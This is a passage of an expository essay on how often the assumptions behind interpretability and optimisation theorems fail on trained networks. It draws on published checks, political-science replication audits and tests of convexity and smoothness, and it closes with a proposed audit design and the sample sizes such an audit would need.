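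Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number to the model itself, which changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the minor paraphrases. If the model's computation changes, a faithful SAE should show different features. But the prediction stayed the same for the other 79%. The 21% also comes from real paraphrases, while the two or three features come from the worst case in a box. One could separate the two explanations by comparing the features only for paraphrases that barely change the model's predictions.

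Each certificate also covers only one layer. Ladner and Althoff built each box from the activations they recorded at that layer, so a new paraphrase could fall outside the box. To cover the whole model, they would have to show that each block maps every point in its box into the next block's box. The boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2, and enlarging them would loosen the error bounds again.

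## How often do published assumptions fail?

Nobody appears to have counted how often the assumptions of interpretability theorems fail on trained networks. The closest to a count is Sarpong and Commey's survey of feature attribution, which sorts 105 works by their role in the field. It lists 26 works that characterise methods by axioms, 20 that evaluate methods and 15 that document failures, with some works in more than one group. But Sarpong and Commey chose the works to fill out a taxonomy, not to represent the field, and they note that the figures they quote come from separate experiments and are not a meta-analysis.

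### Ten separate checks

Researchers have published individual checks of these assumptions, and for some theorems, simple arithmetic on published settings is another way to check. The main checks from the preceding sections are below.

| Assumption | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best score rises with the visible area | VGG16 | Fong and colleagues compared the best regions of up to six sizes | Held for 98.45% of images |
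| Restoring a concept never undoes the prediction | Five image models | Canizales and colleagues restored ten concepts one at a time, for eight behaviours | Failed in 0.9% to 47.5% of checks |
| Feature effects add up | A small decision tree | Kumar and colleagues computed Shapley residuals | Failed: 0.69, where the maximum is 0.71 |
| Similar inputs get similar outputs | Four classifiers on each of seven datasets | Khan and colleagues compared pairs of real inputs | No pass mark; the predicted minimum for astuteness ranged from 0.18 to 0.95 |
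| The Lipschitz constant is small | One neural network | *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* gave bounds from sampling and from the layers | Between 19.28 and 727 |
| Longer texts do not make attention steeper | BERT | Castin and colleagues measured steepness on real passages | Failed: steepness grew roughly as the fourth root of length |
| No two dictionary directions are too similar | SAEs on Pythia-160M | The Welch bound, applied to the settings of Nelson and colleagues | Failed: 40 active features, where at most 15 could meet the condition |
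| The reconstruction error is small enough | SAEs on Pythia-160M | The theorem's limit, compared with the best SAE of Nelson and colleagues | Failed: 14.8%, where the limit is at most 0.0045% |
| True features are sparse and dissimilar | A small reasoning model | Zhang and colleagues measured the SAE's own dictionary and codes | Passed, but almost no result could have counted as a failure |
| Different prompts have different activations | Six language models | Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons | No failure found |

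Dividing the number of failures by ten would not give a meaningful rate, partly because the result depends on how failures are counted. In the concept experiment, restoring concepts undid at least some predictions for every behaviour, so the strict assumption failed for all eight. If a behaviour counts as a failure only when more than 20% of its checks fail, five of the eight fail. With a limit of 40%, only one does.

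Authors also choose what to test. An author whose assumption fails badly may drop the theorem or leave out the test, which makes failures look rarer. A critic of a method will look for striking failures, which makes them look more common. Nobody knows which bias is larger. *Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment* (2019) warns of a similar problem in large replication projects, where selection affects which results enter the sample. It advises ruling out publication bias as the whole explanation before concluding anything about the number of false claims.

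The tests also differ in power. If two assumptions each fail on 40% of networks, a test that catches 90% of the failures would give a failure rate of 36%, and one that catches 10% would give 4%. The check by Zhang and colleagues had almost no power, while the Welch bound gives a definite answer without any data.

The table leaves out assumptions that nobody tested. Møller and colleagues did not test whether the best sets of features are nested, and Nelson and colleagues report no measurement of whether features occur with different combinations of other features. Untested assumptions may fail at a different rate from tested ones.

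### Counts from political science

Political scientists have measured how often published assumptions fail by collecting the eligible articles from a few leading journals, rerunning the main analyses with the original data, and applying the same tests to each.

One such count concerns interaction effects. A regression with an interaction term assumes that the effect of one variable changes linearly with another. If training raises pay by $0.20 an hour for workers with no experience and by $0.30 for those with five years, the model implies a raise of $0.40 at ten years, although the benefit might peak at five. The teaching guide *Interaction Debate* describes an influential 2019 paper on this problem, in which the political scientists Jens Hainmueller, Jonathan Mummolo and Yiqing Xu re-examined 46 interaction effects from 22 articles published in five journals between 2006 and 2015.

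*How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (Lal, Lockhart et al., 2023) reproduced a main result from 67 of 114 articles in three journals. Those 67 articles contained 70 separate designs. *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (Chiu, Lan et al., 2023) found 102 articles in the same journals that used repeated observations to estimate the effect of a yes-or-no treatment. Of these, 64 used the standard regression model, and the paper reproduced 49 of those 64.

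| Assumption | Cases tested | What counted as a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interaction effect is linear | 42 effects | A test rejects the straight line in favour of a more flexible model | About 52% |
| The instrument predicts the treatment well enough | 70 designs | An F-statistic below 10, a common rule of thumb | 11% |
| Trends are parallel | 49 studies | Large departures before the treatment, and a significant test | At least 12% |
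| Trends are parallel | 44 studies | A significant test | 27% |
| The result survives mildly unparallel trends | 42 studies | The effect is no longer significant | 81% |

The last three rows come from a single set of studies, so one could report 12%, 27% or 81%, depending on the row. Chiu and colleagues reserved the label "highly implausible" for six studies in which the departures before the treatment were both statistically significant and large compared with the estimates after it. They required both because in a large sample even a harmless difference in trends can be significant. The other studies may also violate the assumption, since many had too little data to detect a violation.

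The 81% is the share of effects that were not significant when the assumption was allowed to be slightly wrong. Chiu and colleagues adapted the relative limit of Rambachan and Roth. They corrected each estimate for the bias visible just before the treatment, then let the trends diverge further in each period by up to half the largest change seen earlier. Eight of the 42 effects were significant under this test. But 14 of the 42 were insignificant with the newer estimator even if trends were exactly parallel, so much of the 81% reflects low power. Chiu and colleagues stress that these studies are not necessarily wrong.

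Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu scored each effect on three problems: nonlinearity, estimates that extrapolated far beyond most of the data, and no significant difference in the effect between low and high values of the second variable. Of the 41 effects with enough data for all three tests, four had none of the problems and seven had all of them. A small study has little power to detect either a curve or a difference between low and high values, so it tends to pass the linearity test and fail the comparison. The method is also in dispute. *Interaction Debate* contrasts their flexible model, which divides the second variable into a few bins, with generalized additive models, which fit smooth curves.

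For instrumental variables, the 11% covers only the assumption that is easy to test. The other assumption, that the instrument is unrelated to everything else that affects the outcome, can't be tested directly with a single instrument. Lal and colleagues found indirect evidence against it. The instrumental estimate was larger than the least-squares estimate in 68 of the 70 designs, and at least five times as large in 24, although researchers usually use instruments because they think least squares overestimates the effect.

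Invalid instruments could explain this, because their bias grows as the instrument gets weaker. If an instrument's covariance with the other influences on the outcome is 0.02, the bias is 0.04 when its covariance with the treatment is 0.5, but 0.40 when that covariance is 0.05. Weaker instruments were associated with larger ratios between the two estimates, except in experimental designs. However, only 12 designs were experimental, and selective publication could produce a similar pattern. Instrumental estimates typically had standard errors 3.8 times as large as those of least-squares estimates, so they had to be larger to reach significance. Lal and colleagues think biased estimates are widespread but can't tell which ones are biased, so it isn't known how often the most important assumption, that the instrument is valid, fails.

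They also cite the economist Alwyn Young, who found in 2022 that instrumental estimates are more sensitive to outliers than least-squares estimates and that the usual tests understate their uncertainty. Their own results are consistent with his, since seven of the 70 estimates were not significantly different from zero by the original calculations, and the number rose to 13 with one resampling method Young recommends and to 19 with another.

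All these rates leave out articles that nobody could reproduce. Chiu and colleagues could not reproduce 15 of the 64 studies they attempted. They found six clear failures among the rest, so the failure rate for all 64 is between 9% (if trends were acceptable in all 15) and 33% (if all 15 were failures too).

### What optimisation proofs actually use

The closest parallel in machine learning comes from optimisation theorems, which show that a training algorithm will reduce the loss (the network's error on its training data) if the loss function has certain properties. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, checked for two of these properties, convexity and smoothness. They trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the language models BERT and GPT-2, each with two optimisers, AdamW and SGD with momentum.

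A convex function curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl. Researchers already knew that the losses of deep networks are not convex, so a test of the assumption as stated would have been pointless. But many proofs use convexity for only one step, the inequality

$$\sum_t\bigl(F(x_t)-F(x^*)\bigr)\;\le\;\sum_t\langle\nabla F(x_t),\,x_t-x^*\rangle.$$

Here $F$ is the loss, $x_t$ the weights at step $t$ and $x^*$ the reference weights, ideally the best ones. The left side is the total excess loss during training. The rest of the proof shows that the right side grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average excess loss shrinks towards zero.

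Tran and colleagues divide the right side by the left and call the result the convexity ratio. It is at least 1 for a convex function. If it is 0.5, the proof still works, but the bound on the excess loss doubles. The curve $x^2/(1+x^2)$ is not convex because it flattens on both sides. At $x=3$, its height above the minimum is 0.9 and its slope times the distance to the minimum is 0.18, so the ratio is 0.2. The ratio is higher at every point closer to the minimum, so for a training run that stays between −3 and 3, the bound is at most five times as large as for a convex function.

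Tran and colleagues used the final weights from an earlier run as $x^*$. They also checked whether the loss was convex, on average, between consecutive steps.

| Training task | Between consecutive steps | Convexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Convex | At least 1 with AdamW, above 0.5 with SGD |
| BERT | Alternately convex and not | Between 0.1 and 1 |
| GPT-2 | Convex | Negative |
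| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Not convex | Similar to GPT-2 |

The GPT-2 runs passed the local check but violated the proof's inequality. BERT's loss was not convex, yet the inequality held with a bound at most ten times as large. A test of the assumption can therefore be too lenient or too strict, depending on the network.

Testing the inequality is often fairer than testing the assumption, because the assumption implies the inequality but not the reverse. If convexity fails, the same proof may still work under a weaker assumption, but no change of assumptions can make the proof apply to a run where the inequality fails.

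The same approach would work for SHAP. Its stability theorem assumes one Lipschitz constant for all possible inputs, but the proof only requires two inputs to have similar scores at every mask. For images divided into ten regions, a tester can score both images under all 1,024 masks. If the scores never differ by more than 0.01, the sharper bound derived earlier puts the two explanations less than 0.032 apart, even if the network's Lipschitz constant is 727.

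In optimisation, a loss is smooth if its gradient changes at a bounded rate as the weights change. Tran and colleagues found that this rate stayed bounded in every run but was often between a thousand and a million, too high for the loss to count as smooth in practice. It also tended to rise when the learning rate fell, so the result of a smoothness test depends on the training schedule as well as the network and the data.

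Tran and colleagues then looked at how proofs use smoothness. These proofs require each step to point downhill on average, so the product of the step and the gradient before it should be negative. That product is hard to estimate without bias, because the same batch determines both the step and the measured gradient. They therefore multiplied the step by the gradient after it, measured on a new batch. This product was negative in simple convex problems, as they expected, but positive on average in almost every deep-learning run. The exception was GPT-2 on one dataset, where the product became positive when they shuffled the data. They conclude that the standard analysis has trouble explaining why training works.

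But the substitute can give the wrong answer. On the curve $x^2/2$, the gradient at $x$ is $x$. Suppose a step goes from 1 to −0.5, overshooting the minimum. The gradient after the step times the step is $(-0.5)\times(-1.5)=0.75$, which is positive, yet the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125. The proof uses the gradient before the step, which gives $1\times(-1.5)=-1.5$, and the standard argument correctly predicts the fall. The positive products show that optimisers overshoot, not that the proof's inequality fails. Tran and colleagues suggest similar overshooting when they describe an optimiser bouncing between the walls of a narrow ravine.

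More recent work weakens the smoothness assumption. Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, gives each layer its own limit on smoothness, which can rise with the size of that layer's gradient. In training runs of NanoGPT, a small language model, smoothness varied widely between layers, and these limits followed the measured values better than a single constant did. Some improvement was inevitable, because a constant is a special case of the more flexible limit. But Shulgin also proves convergence guarantees from the layer-by-layer assumption, so the better fit brings the theorem closer to the networks people train.

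### Why authors rarely test their assumptions

Authors submitting to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, must complete a checklist. For theoretical results, they say whether the paper states every assumption and gives a complete proof. The guidance on limitations also encourages them to consider how their assumptions might fail in practice, but no item requires them to test those assumptions.

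Authors have little reason to include a test of their theorem's assumptions on real models. They can publish the theorem without one, a passed test adds little to the paper, and a failed test gives reviewers a reason to reject it. Reviewers can find a gap in a proof by reading it, but not an assumption that would have failed on a network nobody tested.

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. Authors would state the value function, the baseline and the axioms their method satisfies. They would also report at least one sanity check, such as whether the explanation changes when the model's weights are randomised, and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability. The last item is a list of known failure modes that might apply. The checklist is presented as a proposal, not an adopted standard.

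Even full compliance would leave many assumptions untested. One of their sample entries describes SHAP scores for a credit-risk model with 14 features. It lists seven axioms that the method satisfies, a passed sanity check and a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. It has no information on whether the model is additive, so a reader can't tell whether the recovery theorem applies. Adding the result of one interaction test would fix this with little extra work.

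Journal rules can make outside checks easier. The *American Journal of Political Science* has required independent verification of results since 2016. Lal and colleagues could reproduce 83% of its eligible articles, compared with 55% and 42% for the two other journals. Interpretability researchers have an advantage in such checks because anyone can download and query an open model without the authors' data.

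### Designing an audit

The audit proposed here could measure how often the assumptions of interpretability theorems fail. It would start with a complete list of theorems from a defined source, such as every paper at three major conferences over three years that proves something about explanations of trained models. The list must include papers without experiments, because a sample of only tested assumptions would have the same problem as the table above.

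The auditors would draw papers at random and choose one theorem from each by a fixed rule, such as the first one mentioned in the abstract. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) describes a similar rule in a large project to replicate psychology experiments. By default, the researchers replicated the last experiment in each article and picked one key result that a single test or effect size could express. Replication rates differed significantly between types of effect, such as main effects and interactions. An audit of theorems should likewise report separate failure rates for smoothness, additivity and sparsity assumptions, because an overall rate would depend on how many theorems of each type were in the sample.

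For each theorem, the auditors would list the assumptions its conclusion depends on, leaving out definitions and any conditions that only shorten the proof. A theorem fails if any of these assumptions fails, so theorems fail more often than individual assumptions do. If a theorem has four assumptions and each independently fails 10% of the time, the theorem fails 34% of the time.

The auditors also need a rule for choosing networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the field has no clear principles for choosing a representative sample of language models. Trott compared attention heads that focus on the previous token across nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia. These heads emerged at about the same point in training, after roughly two billion tokens, but their position in the network varied more.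 Findings from one trained network may therefore hold in other runs of the same model for only some properties. The auditors could test each theorem on the network used in its paper, if there is one, and on a fixed set of public models with several seeds each.

The auditors would publish the tests before running them, including the inputs, the masks, the number of queries and the size of violation that matters. Two definitions of failure would be useful. Under the strict one, an assumption about all inputs fails if the auditors find a single counterexample larger than rounding error. Under the practical one, it fails if the violation makes the explanation wrong by more than a stated amount. The correlation of 0.02 in the earlier SHAP example would be a failure under the strict definition but probably not under the practical one. Where a proof depends on a measurable inequality, the auditors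 should also report whether that inequality holds.

The number of theorems depends on the precision they want. To estimate a failure rate $p$ to within $h$ with 95% confidence, they need about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

theorems. In the worst case, $p=0.5$, this gives 96 theorems for a margin of ten percentage points and 384 for a margin of five. If the complete list contains only 200 theorems, about 65 and 132 are enough, because the sample then covers much of the list. For comparison, if the 49 studies of Chiu and colleagues were a random sample from a larger literature, six failures would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 6% to 24%.

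Auditors need a larger sample of theorems if their tests are imperfect. Suppose 40% of theorems fail and the tests catch 60% of the failures, with no false alarms. The auditors would observe a failure rate of 24% and could recover the true rate by dividing by 0.6. But dividing magnifies the sampling error, so estimating the true rate to within ten points would take about 195 theorems instead of 93. To estimate what share of failures the tests catch, the auditors could plant violations of known size in networks that otherwise satisfy the assumption and count how many the tests detect. This works only if planted violations are about as hard to find as natural ones.

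Some theorems will remain undecided, because the test is too weak or the assumption can't be tested. The auditors should count these separately instead of dropping them. If 30 of 100 theorems fail, 50 pass and 20 are undecided, the failure rate in the sample is between 30% and 50%. Leaving out the undecided theorems would give 37.5%, which is correct only if the undecided theorems fail as often as the others.
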